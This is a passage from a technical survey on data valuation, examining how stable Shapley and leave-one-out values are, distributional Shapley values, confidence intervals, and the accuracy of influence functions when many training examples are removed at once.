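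The model was BERT, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned (trained further) for four tasks. SST-2 and MR require judging whether a film review is positive, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and RTE whether one sentence follows from another.

Retraining BERT for every subset would have taken too long, so they estimated Shapley values with a method of their own called FreeShap. It measures the similarity of two examples by comparing the gradients they produce in the pretrained model. For a training subset S with labels Y, the predicted output for a new text x is

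f(x) = K(x, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ Y

where K holds the similarities. FreeShap computes all the similarities once and uses the relevant part for each subset, so it never has to fine-tune the model. With 500 training examples, its rankings had Spearman correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 with Shapley values estimated by real fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of unstable examples for each size of training set. The last RTE column comes from 2,490 examples instead of 3,000.

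| Task | Value | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Shapley | 56 | 30 | 50 | 46 | 52 |
| SST-2 | Leave-one-out | 44 | 86 | 38 | 90 | 100 |
| MR | Shapley | 24 | 18 | 28 | 44 | 36 |
| MR | Leave-one-out | 44 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| MRPC | Shapley | 26 | 28 | 36 | 48 | 4 |
| MRPC | Leave-one-out | 100 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 98 |
| RTE | Shapley | 58 | 56 | 54 | 66 | 48 |
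| RTE | Leave-one-out | 98 | 86 | 98 | 78 | 100 |

Shapley values were more stable in 18 of the 20 comparisons. But in most of them, at least a third of the examples still changed sign at least once. Deleting every example with a negative Shapley value would often remove different examples if the rest of the data were drawn again.

These percentages are not estimates of β, since one disagreement in five is enough to count an example as unstable. If every value had the same probability β of having the wrong sign, the expected share of unstable examples would be

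1 − (1 − β)⁵ − β⁵

A share of 46% then corresponds to a β of about 12%. If the signs were coin tosses, 94% of examples would be unstable, so most of the leave-one-out results are no better than chance.

The leave-one-out test is very coarse. SST-2 has 872 test reviews, so each value is a whole number of answers divided by 872. One training example, a negative review that reads "seriously, rent the Disney version", had a mean leave-one-out value of −0.00069 (standard deviation 0.00236) across five training sets of 2,000 examples, a net loss of three correct answers over all five. Its Shapley value was positive in all five sets, with a mean of 0.00185 and a standard deviation of 0.00072.

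Applying Chebyshev's inequality to these estimates gives a bound of 0.15 for the Shapley value and about 12 for the leave-one-out value. The second bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues count a value of zero as positive, which further complicates the comparison. An example therefore counts as perfectly stable if removing it changes no answers in any of the five training sets. This could help explain the two SST-2 results where leave-one-out did better.

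The 50 examples are not independent tests either, because they were all added to the same five sets of other examples. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two utilities, and for each set, one of the two is the same for all 50 examples. If that utility is a few answers too high or too low, most of the 50 values shift in the same direction. This may be why the leave-one-out figure for SST-2 falls from 86% to 38% and then rises to 90% as the training set grows. Even if the examples were independent, a figure of 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

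Some of the sign changes in the Shapley values probably come from estimation error. Wang and colleagues averaged 200 random orderings. If an example's marginal contribution typically varies by three answers from one ordering to another, the average has a standard error of about 0.00024, which is larger than the whole variation of 0.00020 they report for one example. They did not recompute values on the same training set, so the share of sign changes due to new data is unknown.

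The largest RTE test used all 2,490 of the task's training examples, so unless Wang and colleagues sampled with replacement, the five training sets were identical. Noise alone would then have made 48% of the Shapley values and all of the leave-one-out values unstable. MRPC has 3,668 training examples, so two random sets of 3,000 share about 82% of their members. That overlap could explain why only 4% of its Shapley values were unstable, but it makes the 48% for RTE harder to explain.

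### Putting error bars on rank stability

In their replication study, Semmler and de Benito Delgado repeated each experiment 20 times and calculated a margin of error for most of their results, using 95% bootstrap intervals. The procedure draws 20 runs from the original 20 with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers. It works well for an average over runs, such as accuracy after removing the top examples, and doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve.

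Like Wang and Jia, they measure rank stability by the share of examples that stay in the top k% in every run. This measure gets stricter as the number of runs grows. If the rankings were unrelated, about 6% of the examples in the top half of one run would stay there through five runs, but only about 1 in 500,000 would through 20. Results from five runs are therefore not comparable with results from 20.

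A bootstrap interval for this measure comes out too high, because drawing 20 runs with replacement gives only about 13 different runs on average, and an example is more likely to stay at the top in 13 runs than in 20. The average correlation between pairs of runs doesn't become stricter with more runs, but its bootstrap must leave out pairs made of two copies of the same run. Choi and colleagues had five runs, which make ten pairs that share runs, and their table gives no intervals.

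In the replication, almost none of the examples ranked highest by Shapley values estimated with truncated sampling stayed at the top in all 20 runs. The data were fixed and the model was a logistic regression with no randomness in training, so Semmler and de Benito Delgado attribute the instability to sampling too few subsets. They cite a theoretical result that implies reliable estimates would need up to 100 times as many samples. When they also redrew the training, validation and test data, class-wise Shapley values were more sensitive than most other methods, though the general trends held.

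### Keeping the validation set fixed

Values can also change when only the validation set changes. Suppose adding an example to a training set corrects three answers among 1,000 validation cases and makes two correct ones wrong. Its marginal contribution to accuracy is 0.001. In a fresh sample of 1,000 cases, both counts would vary by chance, and the contribution would be negative about a quarter of the time.

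More recent work has found that some changes to the validation set shift values in a consistent direction. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation examples without changing the training data. They computed KNN Shapley values with five neighbours on simulated data and six real datasets, including credit card defaults and newsgroup posts. As the noise increased, the values moved towards zero. Their mean and spread fell, and fewer training examples had positive values.

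The fall in the mean is expected given efficiency, since noisy validation examples are harder to predict and leave less total utility to divide. Shen and colleagues attribute the other changes to noise moving each validation example, so that different training examples become its nearest neighbours.

Near a boundary between classes, the new neighbours often have different labels, so positive and negative contributions cancel out, which mainly reduces the spread. Far from a boundary, the prediction usually stays the same, but credit is less concentrated and fewer training examples have a positive total. In a test with two validation examples, the number of positive values fell by about 700 when both were far from a boundary, compared with about 500 and 300 in the other two combinations.

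Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values from each of the two groups of validation examples to match their spread before the noise, then shifts the combined values until the share of positive ones also matches. They report that the corrected distribution is much closer to the original in spread and number of positive values. But this agreement is largely a result of the method, which restores the spread group by group and sets the number of positive values directly. It doesn't show that individual examples regained their original ranks or signs. The correction also requires the values from the clean validation set, which could be used directly instead.

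An auditor comparing two versions of a training set is safest using the same validation examples for both. If a company updates its validation set along with its training data, the auditor can value both training sets on the old validation set and then on the new one. Comparing the training sets on the same validation set shows the effect of the training data, and comparing each training set's values across the two validation sets shows how much they depend on the choice of validation examples.

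## Values averaged over many possible datasets

If a Shapley value depends on which other examples are in the training set, one remedy is to average it over many possible training sets. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called the result the distributional Shapley value. They assume the data are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, P, so a company's training set is one of many it could have drawn.

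### Definition and equivalent form

Let B be a random draw of n − 1 examples from P. The distributional Shapley value of an example z is

ν(z) = average over B of the Shapley value of z in B ∪ {z}

An equivalent form is easier to compute. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, and any k members of B are themselves a random draw from P. The average for size k is therefore the expected marginal contribution of z to k fresh examples, so

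ν(z) = average over S of [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

where S is a fresh sample from P, equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. An estimate requires only drawing such samples, training with and without z, and averaging the differences. The example z doesn't have to belong to anyone's dataset. Efficiency also survives on average: over examples drawn from P, the mean value is the expected gain from training on n examples, divided by n.

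In a variant of the case with identical examples, a model gets a prediction right if its training data include at least one record of a rare type, which makes up 1% of the source. Suppose z is such a record. In any one dataset, its Shapley value is 1 divided by the number of rare records. In a dataset of 100 records that includes z, there is a 37% chance that z is the only rare one and has a value of 1, a 37% chance that there is one other and z has a value of 1/2, and a 26% chance that its value is lower. The distributional value ν(z) is the average of 0.99^k for k from 0 to 99, which is 0.63, a value z does not have in any single dataset. If a dataset contains z and one other rare record, and the company deletes the other one, the Shapley value of z doubles, but ν(z) hardly changes, because it depends on the dataset only through its size.

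### The two stability theorems

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that ν is stable if the utility is. Their condition, Lipschitz stability, limits the effect of exchanging one training example for another. For any set S of k − 1 examples,

|U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S ∪ {z'})| ≤ L(k) × d(z, z')

Here d is a distance between examples, and L(k) is a stability constant that doesn't increase with k.

The theorem for similar examples states that

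|ν(z) − ν(z')| ≤ d(z, z') × average of L(k) for k = 1 to n

The proof uses the equivalent form. Both values average over the same random samples S, so U(S) cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the average of U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S ∪ {z'}). The condition bounds each term in this average.

The theorem for similar distributions compares the value of one example under two sources, P and Q. It uses the Wasserstein distance W(P, Q), the average distance between partners when examples from P are paired with examples from Q as closely as possible:

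|ν_P(z) − ν_Q(z)| ≤ (2/n) × Σ k L(k) × W(P, Q), for k = 1 to n−1

To prove the bound, draw k such pairs and turn the sample from P into the sample from Q by swapping one example at a time. Each swap changes U(S ∪ {z}) and U(S) by at most L(k) times the distance between the two swapped examples, so the marginal contribution changes by at most 2L(k) times that distance. Adding up the k swaps and averaging over the sizes gives the bound.

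Ghorbani and colleagues write that these results don't generally hold for ordinary Shapley values, but close analogues do. The members of two actual datasets of the same size can be paired and swapped in the same way, so the average distance between paired members limits how much an ordinary Shapley value can change. Averaging removes the effect of chance, since the distributional value is the same for any two datasets of equal size from the same source.

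### How the bound compares with the values

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that L(k) falls as C/k, where C is a constant, for kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples. The proof assumes that training penalises complex solutions and that utility is based on a convex loss. A weaker penalty makes C larger. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or utility measured by accuracy.

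With L(k) = C/k, the bound for similar examples is about C × ln(n)/n times their distance, so it shrinks almost as fast as the values themselves. The bound for similar distributions doesn't shrink, because every term k L(k) equals C. The sum is therefore C(n − 1), and the bound is nearly 2C × W(P, Q) however large the dataset.

Suppose C = 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 and the total gain from training is 0.5. With 100 examples, the average value is 0.005 and the bound is 0.02, four times as large. With 10,000 examples, the bound is still 0.02 but the average value is 0.00005, so the bound is 400 times as large as the average value. A value could change sign or grow many times over without violating the theorem.

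For large datasets, a simpler argument often gives a better guarantee. Suppose that adding any example as the k-th member of a training set changes utility by at most 1/k. When n is 10,000, every value then lies within about 0.001 of zero, whatever the source, so two values can differ by at most 0.002, a tenth of the theorem's bound.

The bound is loose because the proof adds the effect of a swap on U(S ∪ {z}) to its effect on U(S), although the two effects largely cancel when z has little influence. Yang and colleagues estimated that interactions shrink as 1/k² under smooth, convex losses. If the effect of a swap on a marginal contribution shrank at the same rate, the bound would fall as ln(n)/n and would grow only logarithmically relative to the values.

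In the proof for kernel methods, examples with different labels are infinitely far apart. If a dataset change alters the class proportions, some examples must be matched with examples that have a different label, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes a fixed utility, so the values can change further if the validation data shift along with the training data.

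### Estimating a mean

Ghorbani and colleagues work out one case exactly, in which the "model" is an average that estimates the mean μ of the source. Let R² be the average squared distance of an example from μ. The utility of a sample is R² minus the squared error of its average, and the utility of no data is zero. The value of z is then

ν(z) = (1/n) × [R² × (1 − 1/n) + c × (R² − ‖z − μ‖²)]

where c is the sum of 1/k² for k from 1 to n, which approaches 1.64. (The published derivation has a sign error that makes c too large, but the form of the result is right.) The first part is an equal share of the expected utility. The second raises the value of examples near the mean and lowers that of distant ones. With one-dimensional data and n = 100, an example more than 1.27 standard deviations from the mean has a negative value. If the data follow a bell curve, this applies to about a fifth of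 them.

The formula can be extended to cover a shift in the source. Suppose the source moves up by 0.1 standard deviations while the target remains the old mean, and z lies half a standard deviation below that mean. The value of z rises by about 20% when n is 100 and by 44% when n is 10,000. A larger sample averages out random error but not the bias from the shift, so an example that offsets the bias becomes relatively more valuable. The change grows with the logarithm of n, far more slowly than the theorem allows.

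*Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* (Kwon, Rivas and Zou, 2020) derives similar formulas for other models. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, an example's value depends on its squared error and its Mahalanobis distance. The squared error is the squared gap between the example's label and the true regression line. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual its inputs are, given how the features vary together. At a given distance, a smaller error means a higher value. For classification, the formulas use a lower bound on the value and cut the computation for 1,000 examples with 30 features from almost two hours to under three seconds. The formulas also avoid training on very small samples, which made the original estimates unstable.

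The regression formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every example, so it can be used to rank examples but not to separate helpful ones from harmful ones. It also gives the same value to any two examples with the same error and distance, even if one has fifty near-copies in the company's dataset and the other has none.

### The data pricing experiment

In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues tested distributional values as prices. A broker offers a set of examples for sale, and each buyer holds a private set of the same size, either 100 or 500 examples. Pricing by ordinary Shapley values would require one party to see both sets before the sale, so the broker publishes distributional values instead. To check them, each buyer combines the two sets and estimates the ordinary Shapley values of the examples on offer.

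The experiment used a different model for each of four public datasets, which covered forest cover types, hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, body postures recorded by wearable sensors, and the diagnosis of electric drives. The rank correlation between the broker's and the buyers' values was generally high, though in the weaker cases it was about 0.6. If 0.6 is Spearman's coefficient and the values follow a bell curve, broker and buyer disagreed about the order of roughly 29% of pairs of examples. On the diabetes data, adding examples to the buyer's set in the broker's order improved accuracy about as quickly as using the buyer's own order, and both did considerably better than a random order.

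The broker and buyers also agreed closely on the total value of the set for sale, but efficiency makes this almost automatic. The two sets have the same size and come from the same source, so each should receive about half of the combined gain. (As described, the broker calculated values for a dataset the size of one set, which would make the broker's total nearly twice the buyers'. The reported agreement suggests that the broker used the combined size.) Errors on individual examples cancel in the total, so agreement on the total is weak evidence that any one price was fair.

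The experiment lacks the most useful comparison, which is with ordinary Shapley values that the broker could have computed on a single dataset and offered as prices. Without their correlation with the buyers' values, it isn't clear how much the averaging helped. It also has no baseline for estimation error, so some of the disagreement may come from the buyers' sampling. The buyers' data came from the same source as the broker's, which is the most favourable case for the method.

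### A typical dataset and the deployed one

A distributional value measures what an example contributes to a typical dataset from a source. This suits a broker who doesn't know what data the buyers already have. An auditor of a deployed model usually wants to know what the example contributed to that model, which was trained on one particular dataset. Averaging over datasets makes the value less relevant to that question. In-Run Data Shapley is more relevant because it values examples for a single training run.

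A record's distributional value can differ greatly from the effect of deleting it from the deployed dataset. The record of a rare type has a distributional value of 0.63 whichever dataset is deployed, but deleting it makes the prediction wrong if the dataset contains no other such record and changes nothing if it contains ten others. The signs can differ too. Many examples changed sign when Wang and colleagues redrew the other training data, so the sign of an average over the redraws may not match the sign in the dataset that the company used.

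Zhang and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023, that distributional Shapley cannot estimate the value of a specific data point. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the definition gives a value to every possible example. But their broker needs the value of that example in a specific changed dataset, which the definition doesn't give. When the third heart patient joins, the broker can't determine what it owes the first patient from an average over other patients who might have joined.

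The averaging also assumes that the other data are fresh draws from the same source, which targeted deletions and new suppliers both violate. If every other owner of a rare record withdraws consent, the remaining record has a Shapley value of 1, and a value of 0.63 calculated from the old source no longer applies. If a tenth of the training data now comes from a new source Q, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new mixtures is a tenth of the distance from P to Q. With L(k) = C/k, the theorem then allows a change of up to 0.2C × W(P, Q), which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

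Nobody can draw unlimited data from P in practice, so Ghorbani and colleagues sampled from a large database instead. They used 9,000 patients to value examples in datasets of up to 1,000, and about 40,000 census records for datasets of up to 5,000. Their theory requires the database to be only modestly larger than the datasets if the error can be about as large as a typical value. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. A company that trains on all its data therefore has none to spare for averaging over datasets of the size it uses.

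### Confidence intervals for Shapley values

An average doesn't show how much an example's Shapley value varies from one dataset to another. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to estimate this variation in *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference*. They argue that, in large datasets, the estimated Shapley value of z approximately follows a bell curve centred on ν(z), with a width that depends on how much any single other example affects z's value.

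The quantity ζ(s) measures this at subset size s. For each choice of another example x, the marginal contribution of z is averaged over random sets of s examples that include x, and ζ(s) is the variance of this average as x changes. Wu and colleagues estimate it either by nested sampling, which follows the definition, or by pick-and-freeze, which needs less computation. Pick-and-freeze draws two sets that share only x and calculates the covariance between the contributions of z to each. Nested sampling tends to overestimate ζ(s) unless the inner averages cover many sets, because the noise left in those averages adds to their variance.

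If the subsets have fewer than m examples, the variance of the estimated value is

1/((n − 1) m²) × Σ s² ζ(s), for s = 1 to m−1

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Wu and colleagues suggest that a buyer could use the interval to check a seller's price.

The interval is for ν(z), not for the Shapley value in the next dataset. Because the values from two independent datasets both vary randomly, a 95% interval around one would contain the other only about 83% of the time. Under the same approximation, if a random share f of the other examples is replaced with fresh ones from the same source, the standard deviation of the change in value is √(2f) times that of the value itself. Replacing a tenth gives a factor of 0.45. This rule doesn't apply to targeted deletions or data from new sources.

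The proof behind these intervals, however, requires m to grow more slowly than the square root of n, so with 10,000 examples it covers only subsets of fewer than about 100. Suppose the marginal contribution of z to s examples is close to 1/(s + 1) and never exceeds it. This contribution then averages about 0.052 over the first 100 subset sizes and 0.001 over all 10,000. The interval would therefore be centred on the value of z in a dataset of 100.

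Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that ζ(s) stays above a fixed positive number, which makes the interval wide enough for the difference not to matter. But they also assume that marginal contributions shrink at least as fast as 1/(s + 1), which forces ζ(s) towards zero and so contradicts the first assumption for large subsets. In the case above, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.001, so the interval would miss the correct value by a wide margin.

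*DUPRE* (2025) predicts the utilities of data subsets instead of training a model on every subset, and calculates uncertainty bands for the resulting Shapley values. In a test with five owners of handwritten digits, the true values always fell within the bands. The bands account for prediction error on a fixed collection of data, but not for changes to that collection. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for the importance of input features rather than training examples.

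*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) is closer to what an auditor needs. It treats each participant's data as a random draw from that participant's own source and estimates the mean and variance of the resulting Shapley values. It also separates variation due to the data from the error from sampling only some orderings. Its experiments include up to 1,000 participants.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the main part of a fixed data owner's value as the number of other owners grows. The result requires independent sources and a utility that varies smoothly with averages of the data. These assumptions exclude many machine-learning utilities, especially those that depend on complex training procedures.

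## Removing many examples at once: influence functions as forecasts

An auditor may want to know what would have happened if a company had left one hospital's records out of its training data. An average over possible datasets doesn't answer this, because the question is about the dataset the company actually used. The auditor could retrain the model without those records, but it takes less compute to add up their attribution scores and use the sum to forecast the result of retraining. However, a method that forecasts well for one record can be very inaccurate for fifty similar ones.

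Influence functions are the easiest scores to examine this way because the forecast has an explicit formula and, for simple models, so does the true effect.

### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the total loss, Σ ℓ_j(θ). At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero. If the weight of example i now falls from 1 to 1 − t, the minimum moves to a new point θ(t), where

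Σ ∇ℓ_j(θ(t)) − t ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to t and setting t to 0 gives the rate at which the parameters start to move:

θ'(0) = H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of example i's loss at the trained parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Deleting the example means going all the way to t = 1. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate, so it forecasts a shift of H⁻¹ g_i. For a quantity f, such as the loss on a test case, the forecast change is

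∇f · H⁻¹ g_i

This adds a second straight-line approximation, because f may curve as the parameters move. For a group, the gradients add up, so the group's forecast is the sum of its members' forecasts. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

An average is the simplest model to try it on. Ten numbers have a mean of 5, and one of them is 14. With half the squared distance as the loss, H is 10 and the gradient for the number 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, so the influence function forecasts that deleting it will lower the mean by 0.9. The other nine numbers have a mean of 4, so the true fall is 1. The forecast is too small because H still counts the deleted number. Without it, H would be 9 and the forecast would be exact.

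### Leverage

Least-squares regression has an exact formula for the same error. Let x_i be the features of example i and r_i its residual, the model's prediction minus the label. The influence function forecasts a shift of H⁻¹ x_i r_i, and the true shift is

H⁻¹ x_i r_i / (1 − h_i), where h_i = x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i

The number h_i is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals how much the model's prediction for example i changes when that example's label changes by one unit. Examples with unusual features have high leverage. Each of the ten numbers has a leverage of 0.1, and 0.9/(1 − 0.1) is indeed 1.

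*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that influence functions can rank the wrong example as the most influential even in linear models, for which researchers often describe them as accurate. The error occurs because influence functions ignore leverage.

For a group S, the true shift is

H⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ r_S, where M = X_S H⁻¹ X_Sᵀ

X_S holds the features of the group's members and r_S their residuals. The diagonal entries of M are the leverages, and the other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how far one member's label moves the prediction for another. The inverse (I − M)⁻¹ expands into I + M + M² + …, and the influence function keeps only the first term, I.

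### Two identical points, each with leverage 0.45

Suppose two identical points have the same residual and a leverage of 0.45 each, and the forecast effect of deleting one of them is 1 unit. Every entry of M is 0.45, so I − M has 0.55 on the diagonal and −0.45 elsewhere. I − M multiplies two equal residuals by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so its inverse multiplies them by 10.

| | Removing one point | Removing both |
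|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1 | 2 |
| Influence function, each point corrected by 1/(1 − h) | 1.82 | 3.64 |
| True effect | 1.82 | 20 |

Correcting each point's score separately makes the forecast exact when one point is deleted. When two points are deleted, it recovers only 1.64 of the missing 18 units, or 9%. The other 91% comes from the cross-leverage between the points, which no correction to the individual scores can account for.

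Deleting the points one at a time explains the jump. The first deletion moves the prediction by 1.82 units. It also raises the remaining point's leverage from 0.45 to 0.82 and multiplies its residual by 1.82, because the deleted twin no longer helps keep the model near that label. The second deletion then moves the prediction by 18.2 units. The remaining point's own score also changes, as with the prediction decided by two identical examples. Its influence function, recomputed after the first deletion, is 3.3 times its original value.

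Summed influence forecasts can be too small even when no single example has high leverage. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the true effect of removing k identical copies, each with leverage h, is the summed forecast multiplied by 1/(1 − kh). This is exact in least squares and approximate in some classifiers. If 50 copies each have a leverage of 0.01, the true effect is twice the summed forecast, but correcting for each copy's leverage individually raises the forecast by only 1%.

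### What the 2019 tests found

Koh and colleagues ran the first large test of influence functions on groups. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and, for each dataset, removed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. To make the task hard, they chose groups whose members shared a feature, lay close together or all had a strong influence on the same test case.

The forecasts were often far too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. When each group contained the examples one crowdworker had written for a language task, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ordering was so accurate. It is not guaranteed to be, since they constructed artificial cases in which the forecast and a much more accurate approximation had opposite signs.

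Part of the explanation is that scaling every forecast by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. If a company deletes a random tenth of a large dataset, the remaining data have nearly the same mix of features, and H shrinks to about 0.9H in every direction. Each forecast is then too small by the same factor, 1/0.9 or 1.11. The ranking can change only when the factor differs between groups.

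### Rescaled Influence Functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the leverage correction to a wider range of models. Their starting point is the Newton step, which replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact for least squares and usually close for logistic regression, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. Rescaled influence functions take a Newton step for each example alone and add up the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each ordinary influence by 1 − h_i, with

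h_i = p_i (1 − p_i) x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i

where p_i is the predicted probability for example i. The extra computation was negligible in their experiments.

The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its examples. In a regression with no penalty on large parameters, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, d, so their average over n examples is d/n. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001 and the correction is trivial. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, it is 0.5, so deleting a typical example has about twice the forecast effect. A penalty lowers the leverages because it constrains the parameters regardless of which examples remain.

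Rubinstein and Hopkins used six datasets. In each case, a pretrained network or a word count turned the raw data into features, and a logistic regression separated two classes.

| Dataset | Task | Features (d) | Training examples (n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
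| DogFish | dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the result with each forecast. Some groups were random, some contained the examples closest to a randomly chosen one, and some came from the examples with the largest influence. They measured the predicted probabilities and loss on a set of test cases, and the loss on the full training set.

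Rubinstein and Hopkins show the errors only in scatter plots, without numbers. The rescaled forecasts lie close to the true effects almost everywhere, though errors are visible on ESC-50, and the ordinary forecasts are usually too small. On CatDog, the ordinary forecasts also ranked the groups incorrectly, because the size of the error depended on how each group was chosen. This is a real-data counterexample to the 2019 pattern.

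Two further tests fit the explanation about parameters and examples. As the samples of IMDB reviews got smaller, the ordinary forecasts got worse, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate until the smallest samples. On DogFish, the ordinary forecasts became accurate only under a strong penalty. The penalty also affects how far the main results generalise, because Rubinstein and Hopkins set it to 0.00001 on the datasets new to their study, and ordinary influence functions do worst when the penalty is weak.

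They also planted a mislabelled copy of a test image in the training data and forecast the effect of removing it. The rescaled forecast was much closer, as one would expect, since the correction is designed for removing a single example.

For groups, the method still adds up the individual forecasts, so it would forecast 3.64 units for the two identical points instead of 20. Its main theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled forecast and the Newton step, but only for groups of at most 1/(2δC) examples, where δ is the largest cross-leverage in the dataset and C is the largest individual correction. With the two identical points, δ is at least 0.45 and C is at least 1.82, so the maximum group size is at most about 0.6 and the theorem doesn't apply to any group.

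For data that resemble random noise, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the relative error is small when k√d/n is far below 1, where k is the number of examples removed. When 5% of the data is removed, this ratio is between 1.1 and 2.9 for their five datasets, so the forecasts in the plots are more accurate than the theory guarantees. The rescaled forecasts agreed with the Newton steps, which include the cross-leverages, so the examples in these groups can't have interacted much. Images that are close together in a space of 2,048 features are still far from being copies, so the experiments provide little evidence about an artist's near-identical works or a record that appears in the data 50 times.

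### Random deletions and worst-case ones

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) uses the term "additivity assumption" for the underlying premise that the influence of a set of training data on any prediction is the sum of the influences of its members. Gunn accepts that this approximation can be good when the deletions are random, but objects that it can be poor in the worst case, and that requests to remove many closely related examples are among the most important uses. More computation doesn't fix this, because even exactly computed individual influences may not add up to the influence of the whole set.

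Some theory supports the favourable results. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the effect of deleting a group, averaged over random training sets, equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term. As with distributional Shapley values, though, what holds on average may not hold for a particular deletion from a particular dataset.

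Hu and colleagues also prove the unfavourable half, showing that adding up individual effects in least squares can fail to find the most influential group even when every individual effect is exact. One cause is amplification, as with the identical points. The other is cancellation, in which deleting a second example partly undoes the effect of deleting the first. Suppose example i has a residual of −3 and a leverage of 0.4, example j has a residual of 1, and their cross-leverage is 0.3. Deleting i changes the residual of j to 1 − 0.3 × 3/0.6 = −0.5. Because the residual has changed sign, deleting j as well can push the result in the opposite direction from the one its score indicates.

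Such groups can be very small. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) cite a trial of small loans where dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. They tested whether various methods could detect that dropping less than 1% of the data would reverse a regression's conclusion. Additive methods, including one that sums exact individual effects, sometimes missed this because one outlier masked another. A simple greedy procedure, which deletes the most influential example, refits the model and rescores the rest, passed all their tests. Refitting a regression takes little compute, but each refit of a large neural network is a full training run.

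Heo and colleagues found similar failures beyond regression. They removed groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. The rank correlation between ordinary forecasts and the results of retraining was strong for handwritten digits but close to zero for the harder combinations.

### Adding interactions to the forecast

Heo and colleagues keep the influence function's estimate of how the parameters move but allow for the curvature of f. If u is the forecast parameter shift for the whole group and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, the new forecast is

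∇f · u + ½ uᵀ H_f u

The second part contains a term for every pair of examples in the group. It improved the rank correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

This corrects a different error from the one in the two-point example. If the model's prediction for a test case is 3 units too high, its loss, measured as half the squared error, is 4.5. The influence function forecasts that deleting the two points will lower the prediction by 2 units and the loss by 3 × 2 = 6, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. The pairwise term adds back ½ × 2² = 2, giving a fall of 4, which is exactly right for a shift of 2 units. But the true shift is 20 units, which leaves the prediction 17 units too low and raises the loss to 144.5. If f is the prediction itself rather than the loss, the correction is zero in a linear model, because the prediction is linear in the parameters.

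The pairwise term also helped in choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 57.3 when trained on examples chosen by summed influence, 63.0 on random examples, and 66.9 on examples chosen with the pairwise term. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19.4 with summed influence and 46.8 with random choice. In smaller tests, where they could check the selection directly, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes.

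Gunn's alternative goes beyond pairs. Let w record how much of each example training leaves out, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. With the random seed fixed, the outcome is a function f(w), and its Taylor series has a term for each example, a term for each pair, a term for each triple, and so on. The single-example terms alone make up an additive forecast. A dataset of a million examples has a trillion pair terms, so Gunn stores random summaries of them:

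1. Draw a random complex number for each training example.
2. Run the training with these numbers, multiplied by a variable z, in place of w, and carry every quantity through the computation as a short polynomial in z. In the result, the coefficient of z² summarises all the pair terms and the coefficient of z³ all the triples.
3. Repeat this with k sets of random numbers and store the results.
4. To forecast a deletion, weight each stored coefficient according to the random numbers of the deleted examples, then combine the k estimates.

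Researchers can use the stored runs to answer questions that nobody had thought of during training, such as how likely the model would have been to produce a certain text if a certain author's work had been left out of the training data.

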